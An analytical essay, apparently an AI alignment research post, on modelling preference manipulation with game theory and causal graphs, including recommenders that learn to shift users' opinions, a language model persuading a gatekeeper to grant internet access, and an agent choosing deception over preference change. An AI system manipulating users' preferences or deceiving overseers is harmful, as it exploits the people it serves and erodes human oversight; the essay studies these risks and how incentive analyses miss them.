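Competition can favour certain visible preferences even if nobody chooses them. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models people act on their preferences, but their reproductive success depends on material payoffs, so a preference spreads if the people who have it earn higher payoffs than others, whatever they were trying to achieve. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) uses this approach to explain why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. In its model, mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully.

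A prisoner's dilemma shows how much the effect of preferences depends on whether others can observe them. The table gives one player's material payoff, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

A materialist wants only the material payoff and always defects, because defecting earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Someone with a conscience feels guilty about cheating a cooperator, which lowers the utility of doing so from 4 to 2. This person prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still defects against a defector.

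Suppose 10% of the population have a conscience, the rest are materialists, people meet at random, and everyone can see which type the other person is. Every meeting that involves a materialist ends in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. Two people with a conscience can cooperate and get 3 each, or they can get stuck in mutual defection and do no worse than materialists. If they cooperate, people with a conscience average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, while materialists get 1, so conscience spreads.

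Now suppose nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Someone with a conscience has a 90% chance of meeting a materialist. Even if everyone else with a conscience cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, even after guilt. So everyone defects, and conscience brings no advantage. If 60% have a conscience, cooperating is worth 1.8 to them and defecting 1.6, so they can sustain cooperation among themselves. But a materialist in that population averages a material payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 1.8 for those who cooperate. The materialists multiply until fewer than half the population have a conscience, and cooperation then collapses.

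The example fits more general results. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, stable preferences lead to Nash equilibria of the game in material payoffs, and mutual defection is the only such equilibrium in the table. This restricts what people do more than what they want, since a conscience that never affects anyone's choice does not lower its holder's payoff and can persist. For visible preferences, *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that stable behaviour must be efficient if any utility function can arise. Mutants can invade an inefficient population through what biologists and economists call a secret handshake. They treat the existing population as everyone else does but cooperate when they recognise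 each other, as the people with a conscience do.

Visibility doesn't favour all kinds of kindness, since someone who visibly enjoyed cooperating with everybody would get 0 from every materialist. The post also points out that some earlier models exclude players who commit to an action regardless of what they believe about the other player. If a model includes them, maximising a utility function that includes concern for others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy. A visible preference is useful here partly because it serves as a commitment, so an agent with another way to commit may not need it.

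### Newcomb's problem

Someone who can predict an agent's choices may not need to see its preferences. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. People who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, while people who take both win an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

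*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the problem with a mechanised causal graph, in which the person's winnings depend on both the decision and the prediction. An arrow runs from the person's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, but none runs from the decision to the prediction, because the predictor has finished before the person chooses. Suppose an experimenter forces someone who always takes both boxes to leave the $1,000 behind, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. This cuts the decision off from the decision rule, and the opaque box is still 99% likely to be empty. If the experimenter had changed the decision rule before the prediction, the box would be 99% likely to be full.

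Decision theorists disagree about what the person should do. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal effects, which is to take both boxes, because their contents can no longer change. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is to take only the opaque box. Functional decision theory also recommends taking only the opaque box, because it tells the person to choose how they would like every instance of their decision procedure to behave, including any model of it that the predictor uses.

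MacDermott and colleagues leave the utility mechanism out of their graph, but if it is added as θ, the action-only assumption fails. For example, one person might want money and normally take both boxes, while another finds the $1,000 so repellent that they would leave it. If the experimenter forces the first person to take only the opaque box and the second does so freely, they perform the same action, but the first probably gets nothing and the second probably gets a million. The policy-only version can still hold, because θ influences the prediction only through the decision rule. It would fail if the predictor filled the box according to a questionnaire about what the person liked, without working out what they would do.

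In a version where both boxes are transparent, the prediction has to depend on the person's decision rule and not on their decision. Suppose the person leaves the $1,000 behind only when the other box is empty. A predictor who fills the box whenever it expects the person to leave the $1,000 will then always be wrong, however skilled it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor base its prediction on what the person would do on seeing a full box, which is well defined even if the person never sees one. People who would take both boxes on seeing the million therefore usually find the second box empty, because of a part of their policy that they seldom carry out.

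### Fair problems

Defenders of causal decision theory have objected that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that the problem is fair. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's predictor rewards people who predictably take one box, whatever their reasons. A mind reader who paid $1 million to anyone who followed evidential decision theory would be unfair, and so would one who paid people for what they would do in some other problem. No decision theory could do best in all such cases.

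This notion of fairness resembles the policy-only version of the assumption, because under both, the world may respond to what an agent would do but not to its reasons. Fairness is narrower in one way, as it excludes rewards for what the agent would do in other situations. It is also hard to define precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine punishing anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a particular agent. Only the actions seem to matter, but the original agent always loses, while others may win. They consider this unfair but admit they have no general way to construct the matching problem for a different agent.

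Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer whose program, once started, will publish secrets that cost the victim $1 million unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program only if the victim would pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't target it. If the blackmailer mistakenly targeted refusers 0.09% of the time, refusing would cost $900 on average, which is still better than paying. With an error rate above 0.1%, paying would be cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many people to find it strange to refuse after the blackmail letter has arrived and $1 million is at stake.

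The refuser dislikes the leak as much as anyone else, so its policy protects it, rather than a special hatred of blackmail. This weakens Miller and colleagues' case for changing utility functions. If Alice could inspect the AGI's decision procedure and see that it would pay her, the AGI wouldn't need to acquire a distaste for breaking promises. Miller and colleagues mention functional decision theory but deliberately leave the issue aside. Their argument is most convincing for agents that can't commit in any other way, or whose observers can read their preferences more easily than their policies. It also holds in the case of the villain with the brain scanner, who responds to the utility function itself and so poses an unfair problem.

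### Changing one agent's preferences to influence another

In all these cases, someone else could have an interest in what the agent wants. In the orchard example, A could be a company that insures B's apples and loses 3 whenever C steals them. A can gain by making B vindictive if C notices the change, because C then stays away and B never reports anyone. This is preference manipulation, although A cares only about money and B does nothing before or after the change. In a causal diagram, a directed path runs from A's decision through B's preferences to C's decision and then to A's losses. A can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on B's preferences even though the path doesn't pass through B's actions.

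If C responds only to what B would do, A has options besides changing B's preferences, such as offering B a bonus of 1.5 for reporting a theft. A forgiving B would then get −3 − 1 + 1.5 = −2.5 from reporting, which is better than −3, so B would report. C would stay away, and A would never have to pay the bonus. But if C can't see the contract and judges B by character alone, the bonus won't deter the theft, and A has more reason to try to change B's preferences.

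Changing B's preferences need not protect B. Suppose A and B want the same job, and A gets B to fall in love with travel. The employer notices, worries that B will soon leave, and hires A. The employer has responded to B's preference rather than B's actual policy, since B might have stayed for twenty years. The paperclip example also works with someone else's preferences. An AGI that wants paperclips could make B hate green ones, so that B's enemies produce them to spite B.

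A might find it easier to spread a rumour that B is vindictive or loves travel, which would deceive the third party without changing B's preferences. But a third party who knows that such rumours are useful will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and a real change in B provides it. As other people get better at reading B's preferences, A can achieve less by lying about them and gain more by changing them.

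## The separate assumption that preferences are fixed

An insurer can gain by making B vindictive only if it is able to change what B wants. The action-only assumption doesn't settle whether anyone can do that, but it is easy to think that it does. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A has an outcome goal, so A cares only about world states.
2. B's preferences make no difference to world states except through B's actions.
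3. So B's preferences are cut off from the world that A acts on and cares about.
4. So A can't change B's preferences, and would have no reason to if it could.

Line 1 describes A, and line 2 is the action-only assumption. The mistake is in line 3. The action-only assumption limits how B's preferences can affect the world, but preference manipulation requires something to affect B's preferences. The number on a weather station's display affects the world only through what people do after reading it, yet the weather still changes the number. The same could be true of B's preferences. Line 4 also drops the words "except through B's actions", and A may care a great deal about what B does.

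### Fixed preferences as a formal condition

Let θ be B's preference parameter before the agents act and θ′ its value afterwards. By the ordinary rules of probability, we can split the change in the state and in B's preferences into two factors:

P(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*, *b*) = P(*s′* | *s*, θ, *a*, *b*) × P(θ′ | *s′*, *s*, θ, *a*, *b*)

The action-only assumption lets us delete θ from P(*s′* | *s*, θ, *a*, *b*). It places no restriction on the other factor, which gives the probability of B's next preferences. The fixed-preference assumption restricts only that other factor. It requires

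θ′ = θ, whatever A does

and the same must hold whatever B does and whatever happens by chance.

Suppose an evening of railway films has a 40% chance of giving a traveller a taste for slow journeys. The traveller's tastes affect which ticket they buy, but not how the films play or how the next day's trains run. The action-only assumption therefore holds, but the fixed-preference assumption fails because the films can change what the traveller likes, so the argument's third line doesn't follow.

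*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example, in which the world has only one state. At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Bob rates being shown this content at −100 before his conversion and at 100 after it. His preferences can't affect which state the world is in, because there is only one, yet the system can change them at any step. θ here covers everything that affects Bob's evaluations, including his beliefs and emotions, and conspiracy theorists have acquired new beliefs, so the example isn't purely one of preference change. But the mathematics would be the same if the content changed only his tastes.

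We can rule out preference manipulation without assuming that preferences are fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways in which preferences change. If B gradually lost a taste for sweets and nothing A did could speed this up or slow it down, θ′ would differ from θ, but A still couldn't manipulate B. We only need to assume that B's later preferences don't depend on A's actions by any route, including a slow one. For instance, if A persuaded B's employer to move B to a town where everyone cycles, B might come to love cycling years later.

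Modellers have a practical reason to assume fixed preferences. In the earlier example, the action-only assumption left the modeller with only 90 probability distributions to specify. If B's preferences can change, the modeller may need to specify another 4,500 for B's next preferences, even if those preferences don't depend on the next state.

### Four combinations

Either assumption can hold without the other.

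| | B's preferences are fixed | B's preferences can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Action-only assumption holds** | Standard game: bidders in a sealed-bid auction | Ordinary persuasion: films give a traveller a taste for slow trains |
| **Action-only assumption fails** | Transparent agent with fixed goals: a guard robot with a published, permanent goal | Visible self-modification: an AGI lets Alice watch it acquire a distaste for breaking promises |

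In the auction, suppose A bids $30 for a painting and B bids $40, and neither knows how much the other wants it. B gets the painting whether B loves it or plans to resell it, and bidding doesn't change how much either of them wants it. Hammond and colleagues build fixed preferences into their mechanised games by giving each utility parameter a single value and no incoming arrows. If an experimenter changes the parameter before the players choose their policies, they treat the result as a slightly different game. We can therefore compare an auction in which B values the painting at $50 with one in which B values it at $20, but no bid can change B's value from one to the other.

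The guard robot's maker stores its goal in memory that nobody can rewrite and publishes the contents. Burglars read that the robot cares only about catching burglars, and they stay away. The robot's goal affects them without the robot having to act, so the action-only assumption fails. The burglars now go to the house next door, whose owner might wish the robot wanted something else, but he can't change its goal.

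Visible self-modification involves both a change in preferences and an audience. MacIntosh discusses situations in which other people will choose in an agent's favour only if the agent isn't set on maximising its current preferences. The philosopher David Gauthier proposes that the agent adopt a disposition that keeps it from maximising. This changes the agent's policy but not what it wants, so even an agent with fixed preferences can do it. MacIntosh proposes that the agent revise the preferences themselves, which requires θ to be changeable. If only B can rewrite B's preferences, A has to give B a reason to do so, as the villain with the brain scanner does.

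Whether A can manipulate B's preferences therefore depends on the column of the table. The row matters for how a change in B's preferences would affect anything else.

### Two ways to model a changeable preference

A mechanised causal graph can represent a change in B's preferences with an arrow into the mechanism of B's utility. The arrow has to start at A's decision rule rather than at a particular action of A's, because the graphs that Kenton and colleagues define have no arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. This suits gradual influence over many rounds, such as a company's practice of advertising sweets to children, better than the effect of a single film.

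Kenton and colleagues' Assumption 4, that terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions, allows such an arrow into B's utility mechanism. The arrow would be terminal only if the mechanism stopped responding to A's decision rule once an experimenter cut B's utility off from its children. If the utility node has no children, there is nothing to cut, and the mechanism keeps responding. The arrow is therefore non-terminal, so Assumption 4 doesn't apply to it.

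The arrow disappears if we convert the graph into an influence diagram, which leaves out the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for restoring the mechanisms adds arrows between them only where those arrows enter a decision rule. It can't restore an arrow into B's utility mechanism, because the diagram doesn't record it.

Their Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the conversion loses nothing. The graph must come from a game that satisfies the paper's assumptions, and every mechanism that receives an arrow from another mechanism must receive at least one terminal edge. Since Assumption 4 allows terminal edges only for decisions, these conditions rule out arrows into utility mechanisms. A modeller who starts from an influence diagram and adds mechanisms by this procedure therefore gets fixed utility mechanisms without having chosen to fix them.

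Losing such an arrow can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. *Agent Incentives* proposes a recommender whose utility comes from the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than from the user's actual clicks. In the influence diagram, no path runs from the recommended posts through the user's changed opinions to the recommender's utility, so the recommender appears to have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the designers obtained the user model. If the designers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how posts affect people's opinions would change the data, then the predictions, and then the recommender's policy. In the mechanised graph, arrows run from the mechanism of the changed opinions to the mechanism of the recommender's utility, and from there to its decision rule. The recommender may then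 be influencing people in a goal-directed way that the influence diagram doesn't show.

The arrow here enters the recommender's own utility mechanism rather than the user's, and Kenton and colleagues think the proposal was probably written with another kind of user model in mind. But they conclude more generally that we can trust an incentive analysis based on an influence diagram only when no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows. This qualifies the rule that an instrumental control incentive requires a directed path through the diagram.

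The other way to model a changeable preference is to make θ an ordinary variable. An arrow runs from A's decision to θ, another from θ to B's decision, and a third from θ to B's utility. All three are object-level arrows, so influence diagrams keep them. Kenton and colleagues mention a user's preferences as a good example of a variable to include, provided the modeller can say how to measure and intervene on them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) usually considers utilities that depend on one object-level variable, but its definition allows several, and θ could be one of them.

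Suppose flying is worth 3 to the traveller either way, while the train is worth 1 to someone who cares about speed and 4 to someone who enjoys a slow journey. These numbers form a single payoff function, which never changes. The films can change θ, and the traveller's best choice changes with it. If the films have a 40% chance of success, showing them raises the probability that the traveller takes the train from 0 to 40%.

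A drawback of this method is that its single payoff function forces us to compare a person's satisfaction under one set of preferences with their satisfaction under another, and neither set specifies how to do that. In the model, successful films raise the traveller's payoff from 3 to 4, so they seem to benefit the traveller, but by the preferences the traveller had before the films, taking the train is a loss of 2. Carroll, Foote and colleagues avoid building in a comparison by keeping a separate reward function for each value of θ, so the same event can have several evaluations.

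A payoff function that includes θ also makes it possible to call preferences fixed when they aren't. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mention someone who has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants an assistant to serve it. One can reasonably say that this person's preferences haven't changed, because they always included wanting breakfast only when hungry. One could also say that the traveller's preferences always included taking the train after watching enough railway films. But describing the preferences this way doesn't stop A from getting its way by showing the films. The fixed-preference assumption excludes manipulation only if θ contains whatever the modeller would ordinarily call B's preferences.

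### Independent mechanisms

Research on causality offers a possible justification for fixed preferences. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one variable's mechanism doesn't change the mechanisms of other variables, and that knowing one mechanism provides no information about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in how mountainous they are, but the physical law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same everywhere. If utility functions were like this law, nobody's policy could affect them.

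But a model with agents already violates the principle, because agents such as the mouse adapt their decision rules to other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues note that a game's mechanisms are all independent only in the extreme case where agents choose their decision rules without regard to anything else in the game. Kenton and colleagues assume a weak form of the principle (their Assumption 4) that lets decision rules respond to other mechanisms. They expect the full principle to fail for sociological data and for data that learning systems generate during training.

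Their objection concerns policies, so it doesn't show that tastes change. Whether they do is a question of fact about the agents in the model. A chess program's makers can give it a goal that no move will alter, but people's goals can change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises most alignment methods for assuming that preferences are static and "asocial", meaning independent of social norms and of what other people want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* claims that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any set of values. It states this as a premise, without measurements, but a much weaker claim, if true, would refute the fixed-preference assumption.

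A defender of the assumption could reply that people have stable underlying preferences and discover them gradually. Someone who comes to like olives at thirty might have had an underlying preference for them all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that this reply works for some cases, as does satisfying the preferences a person would have if better informed. It argues that neither approach covers genuine changes in value, in which even a person's informed preferences change.

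If θ is an ordinary variable, the principle of independent mechanisms doesn't rule out preference change. The rule that films create a taste for slow trains 40% of the time can be as stable as the law about altitude. A can exploit this rule because it is stable.

### Preferences as part of the world

A more basic objection to separating the two assumptions this way is that preferences are physically part of the world. If A changes B's preferences, A has rearranged some neurons or memory cells, so the world is different before B does anything. It may then seem wrong to say that preferences affect the world only through actions, or to ask separately whether the world can affect preferences.

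The answer depends on what the model counts as a world state. *Understanding agent preferences* treats possible worlds that are indistinguishable in the model as a single state. If the state covers only trains, flights and weather, two worlds that differ only in the traveller's brain are in the same state. The films physically change the traveller's brain but don't change *s*, so the action-only assumption can still be true. If A has an outcome goal defined over these states, A doesn't care about the change in the traveller's brain for its own sake.

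If the state includes a full description of the traveller's brain, then θ is a function of the state, θ = *f*(*s*). The action-only equation then holds trivially, and no experimenter can test the causal claim by changing θ while holding *s* fixed. Kenton and colleagues advise against including two such variables in one model, because no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. The fixed-preference assumption still makes sense, and requires that *f*(*s′*) = *f*(*s*) for every transition that can occur.

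The objection therefore doesn't support the claim that A can't manipulate B. If preferences are part of the state and A's actions can change the state, A can change preferences unless the transition function prevents it. A's outcome goal could even be about B's brain, since world states now describe it.

A third option is to include both the agent's internal states and the environment's states but list them separately, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does. With 10 environmental states and 50 possible preferences, the combined model has 500 states. If preferences are fixed, these fall into 50 groups of 10, and the world never leaves the group it starts in. If the action-only assumption holds, the environment follows the same rules in every group. The two assumptions remain independent even though preferences are now part of the modeled world, because whether the world can move between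 groups is a separate question from whether the environment follows the same rules in each.

The modeller still has to decide which variable should represent each physical effect. Suppose A gives B a drug that makes B love gambling and also makes B drowsy. Drowsiness affects B's driving, so it belongs in the environment's state or another variable that can affect accidents. The new preference doesn't cause the drowsiness, because B would be just as drowsy if the drug had failed to change B's tastes, so the action-only assumption can still hold. It would fail if the love of gambling itself kept B awake at night and the model didn't count lying awake as one of B's actions.

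We also can't tell from the kind of model whether the preferences in it are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen how to score whole histories of states, preferences and actions, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent a problem with changing preferences. In their construction, each state records the entire history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the whole history. The reward function never changes, but it represents the AI system's objective rather than the person's preferences. Those preferences are recorded in the states, and the system's actions can change them.

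## Changing preferences in order to change behaviour

Suppose A has an outcome goal, so that A's utility depends only on the next state *s′*. Under the action-only assumption, B's preferences θ can affect the state only through B's actions. A therefore has a reason to change θ only if doing so would change B's action, and B's new action would change the state in a way that increases A's utility.

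Suppose B acts after A, with whatever preferences B then has. Let *u* be A's utility function and V(*b*) the utility A can expect if B takes action *b*:

V(*b*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) × *u*(*s′*), summed over all *s′*

Before we subtract any cost, changing B's preferences from θ to θ′ is worth

Σ [π(*b* | *s*, θ′) − π(*b* | *s*, θ)] × V(*b*), summed over all *b*

This is zero if B would act the same way with either set of preferences, or if V(*b*) is the same for every action B might take. For example, if fog has grounded every flight, the assistant gains nothing by making the traveller fonder of trains, because the traveller will take the train anyway. If the assistant earns the same commission on train and plane tickets, it gains nothing even if the traveller switches.

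Changes in beliefs have the same limit. *Alignment of Language Agents* gives the example of a language model that persuades a human gatekeeper to let it use the internet freely. Kenton and colleagues worry about this because the gatekeeper's decision controls what the model can do. In a game from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player goes left or right and judges each direction by its worst possible payoff. Without new information, this player goes right, and the other player gets 2. If the other player first reveals some information, the cautious player goes left and the other player gets 3. Revealing information changes the choice only if it raises the cautious player's worst possible payoff from going left above the worst possible payoff from going right.

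### A project that B can block

An example with illustrative numbers shows how A's gain from changing B's preferences depends on B's power. A wants a board to approve a project, and gets 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With probability 0.8, B wants to block the project; otherwise B supports it. Before B votes, A can run a campaign at cost *c*, which turns an objecting B into a supporter with probability 0.9. The campaign changes B's preferences but not B's beliefs about the project. B's power is λ, the probability that the board follows B's vote. Otherwise the board approves the project. A can't tell in advance whether B objects, so a campaign costs A *c* either way.

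Without the campaign, the board blocks the project with probability 0.8λ, and A expects 10 − 8λ. With the campaign, B still objects with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and A expects 10 − 0.8λ − *c*. A's expected gain from the campaign is therefore 7.2λ − *c*.

| Chance that the board honours B's choice (λ) | A's expected utility without the campaign | With the campaign, before its cost | Gain before cost |
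|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the campaign costs 1.8, it is worthwhile only when λ is above 0.25. When λ is 0, A has no reason to change B's preferences, whatever the campaign costs and however much B hates the project.

This does little to help B, who gets the unwanted project anyway. If λ is 1 and A could take away B's vote, doing so would raise A's expected utility from 2 to 10. That gain of 8 is larger than the campaign's 7.2 because the campaign sometimes fails. So a sufficiently powerful A may leave B's preferences alone because it can ignore them. Conversely, a rule that strengthens B's veto also gives A more to gain from changing B's preferences.

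A can still have a motive to change B's preference when λ is low, because the change can last. Suppose the same preference determines B's vote on 20 such projects, and λ is only 0.05. If there were only one project, a campaign that costs 1.8 would gain A 0.36, for a net loss of 1.44. Over all 20 projects, A's net gain would be 20 × 0.36 − 1.8 = 5.4.

A may also have a way to change B's vote that reduces A's own payoff less than the campaign does. Suppose a misleading report reduces A's payoff by 0.5 and gets an objecting B to vote for the project half the time. The report is then worth 4λ − 0.5 to A, which is more than the campaign is worth when λ is below about 0.41. A therefore prefers deceiving B to changing B's preferences when B has little power, and prefers changing B's preferences when B has a lot. If A has a reason to influence B's decision, it has a reason to change B's preferences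 only if no other method works better.

### Defining the incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a counterfactual in which a decision affects utility through one variable only. An earlier version of their work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), illustrates this with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and by changing how many attend. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as though it were online.

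Let U be the agent's utility and U(X_d) its utility if variable X took the value it would have under decision *d*, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision *d* for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes before deciding.

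In the project example, let X be B's preferences after the campaign, and suppose running the campaign reduces A's utility by 1.8. When λ is 1, A's best choice is to run the campaign, which gives an expected utility of 9.2 − 1.8 = 7.4. If A ran the campaign but B's preferences stayed as they would have been without it, A's expected utility would be 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The difference is 7.2, so A has an instrumental control incentive on B's preferences.

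When λ is 0.1, A does best without the campaign and expects a utility of 9.2. If B's preferences changed as though the campaign had happened, but A didn't have to pay for it, A would expect 9.92. Because of this difference of 0.72, A still has an instrumental control incentive, even though the campaign would cost more than it gained. For any λ the difference is 7.2λ, which doesn't depend on the cost *c* because *c* doesn't affect A's utility through B's preferences. A can therefore have an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it could affect its own utility through B's preferences, without finding it worthwhile to do so.

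*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. When λ is 0.1, A has the incentive but doesn't run the campaign, so A doesn't intentionally change B's preferences. If every optimal policy changes a variable that has no influence on the agent's utility, the change is a side effect. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable and doesn't intend the change.

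The graphical criterion, that a directed path must run from the decision through X to a utility node, follows from the definition. If no path runs from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent does. If no path runs from X to utility, changing X does not affect the agent's utility. In both cases, U(X_d) equals U. Conversely, for any diagram that has such a path, Carey, Langlois and colleagues construct a model in which U(X_d) differs from U. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1, and replacing X with the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

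In the project example, the path runs from the campaign through B's preferences, B's vote and the board's approval to A's utility. This path disappears when λ is 0, because B's vote then doesn't affect approval. For every other λ the diagram is the same, although the gain before cost is a hundred times larger at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.01.

The theorem covers a single decision. To apply it to an agent that acts many times, *MONA* (2025) considers each action separately. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns to maximise total reward over time, can have an instrumental control incentive on the current state and every later one. For an agent trained by the paper's method, which rewards each step separately, the incentive covers only the current step's state and rewards. The difference matters if an agent can change someone's tastes today and benefit only later.

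### The recommender's two diagrams

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to the post-choosing algorithm, whose diagram has a path from posts through the user's changed opinions to clicks. They suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the algorithm could get more clicks by showing posts that arouse strong emotions. "Opinions" here covers beliefs as well as preferences, but the path has the same structure as in the project example. Since the algorithm's utility is the number of clicks, the user's choices affect it directly, without an intermediary like the board.

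Koen Holtman gives a numerical example in a comment on a forum post about this work. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees the link to each one only after clicking on the one before. The user clicks on a cat link with probability 50% and on the first panda link with probability 40%, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on every later one. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore show pandas and change what some users like.

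In the second diagram, where utility depends on clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, the recommender predicts a 40% chance of a click on every panda link. Five panda links give only 0.66 predicted clicks, so the recommender shows cats instead.

But the arrow from posts to changed opinions is still there. As Holtman points out, if all the available posts would change the user's mind about something, the recommender will do so whichever it picks. The redesign is meant to stop it from choosing posts in order to change the user's mind.

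### Variables left out of the diagram

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, the post Holtman was commenting on, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that the redesign can fail if an arrow hides a relevant variable. They imagine an algorithm that chooses opponents for players of a mobile game and tries to sell the players expensive items. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with a flashy weapon may think the opponent won because of the weapon and buy one. To prevent this, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases it would predict from the player's original ranking of the items.

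This works if the opponent has either a plain longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword makes the player overrate it. With the original ranking restored, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing from the opponent with the flashy sword.

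Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. An opponent with a mace makes the player rank maces higher, but also teaches the player how to use one. The diagram has no node for this knowledge, so its effect is included in the arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase. Making the right prediction requires knowing what players would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked the two weapons equally. The algorithm has no data on such players, because the knowledge and the ranking always change together.

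The data are therefore consistent with two models. In one, the ranking determines what players buy, so these players would buy the longsword. In the other, their knowledge determines what they buy, so they would buy the mace. If the algorithm learns the second model, it will keep matching new players with mace-wielding opponents, as if the designers had changed nothing. More data may not help much, since anyone who has this combination of knowledge and ranking is likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, which would lead the algorithm to base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

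Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. In reply to the post, one of them agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

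The objection is consistent with the theorem. If we add the player's knowledge to the diagram, and the algorithm has learned the second model, a path runs from the choice of opponent through knowledge to predicted purchases. The algorithm then has an instrumental control incentive on the knowledge but not on the ranking. But it does exactly what an algorithm with an incentive to change the ranking would do, so the theorem's assurance about the ranking doesn't help the player.

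Holtman adds that a modeller can always absorb a node into an arrow, or turn it back into a separate node, without changing the model's predictions. The designers could give the player's knowledge its own node and predict purchases from both the original knowledge and the original ranking. Each further variable they treat this way makes the algorithm worse at selling things, and eventually they might as well choose opponents at random. The same problem arises in the project example if a modeller draws one arrow from A's campaign to B's vote, because the diagram then has no node for B's preferences and the criterion can't reveal an incentive to change them.

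### Learning from users whose opinions have changed

Even if the diagram includes every relevant variable, the recommender's predictions may be based on the wrong data. It needs an accurate model of what each user thought before it showed them anything. Holtman notes that, in practice, designers would have to pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate the users' original opinions from their changed ones.

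Kenton and colleagues found this problem in the redesign, where the rule that uses posts and the model of the user to predict clicks may itself depend on how posts change people's opinions.

This could happen with Holtman's numbers. Suppose the designers show a run of five panda posts to 100 past users. Forty click on the first link, come to like pandas, and click on the other four. The users see 100 + 4 × 40 = 260 links and click on 200 of them, or 77%. If the designers fit the prediction rule to these pooled clicks, it will rate panda posts above cat posts, which users click on 50% of the time. The recommender will then show pandas to new users.

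If panda posts instead never changed anyone's opinion, users would click on 40% of the panda links they saw, wherever the links came in the run, and the recommender would show cats. The recommender therefore adapts to how its posts influence people, even though no arrow runs to its utility from any individual user's changed opinions.

Kenton and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence. If a system would act the same way however its posts affected people, its influence on them is incidental. By this test, the recommender trained on past clicks can count as having goal-directed influence, because it shows panda posts only in a world where those posts win people over.

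A different prediction rule avoids this. Everitt and colleagues specified that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. If each past user sees only one post, 40% click on pandas and 50% on cats, so the prediction rule no longer depends on how posts change opinions. Kenton and colleagues refer to later work on path-specific objectives for a fuller procedure. These objectives leave out selected routes by which a decision affects utility. Holtman points out that using only one post per user leaves much less training data and may make the recommendations considerably worse.

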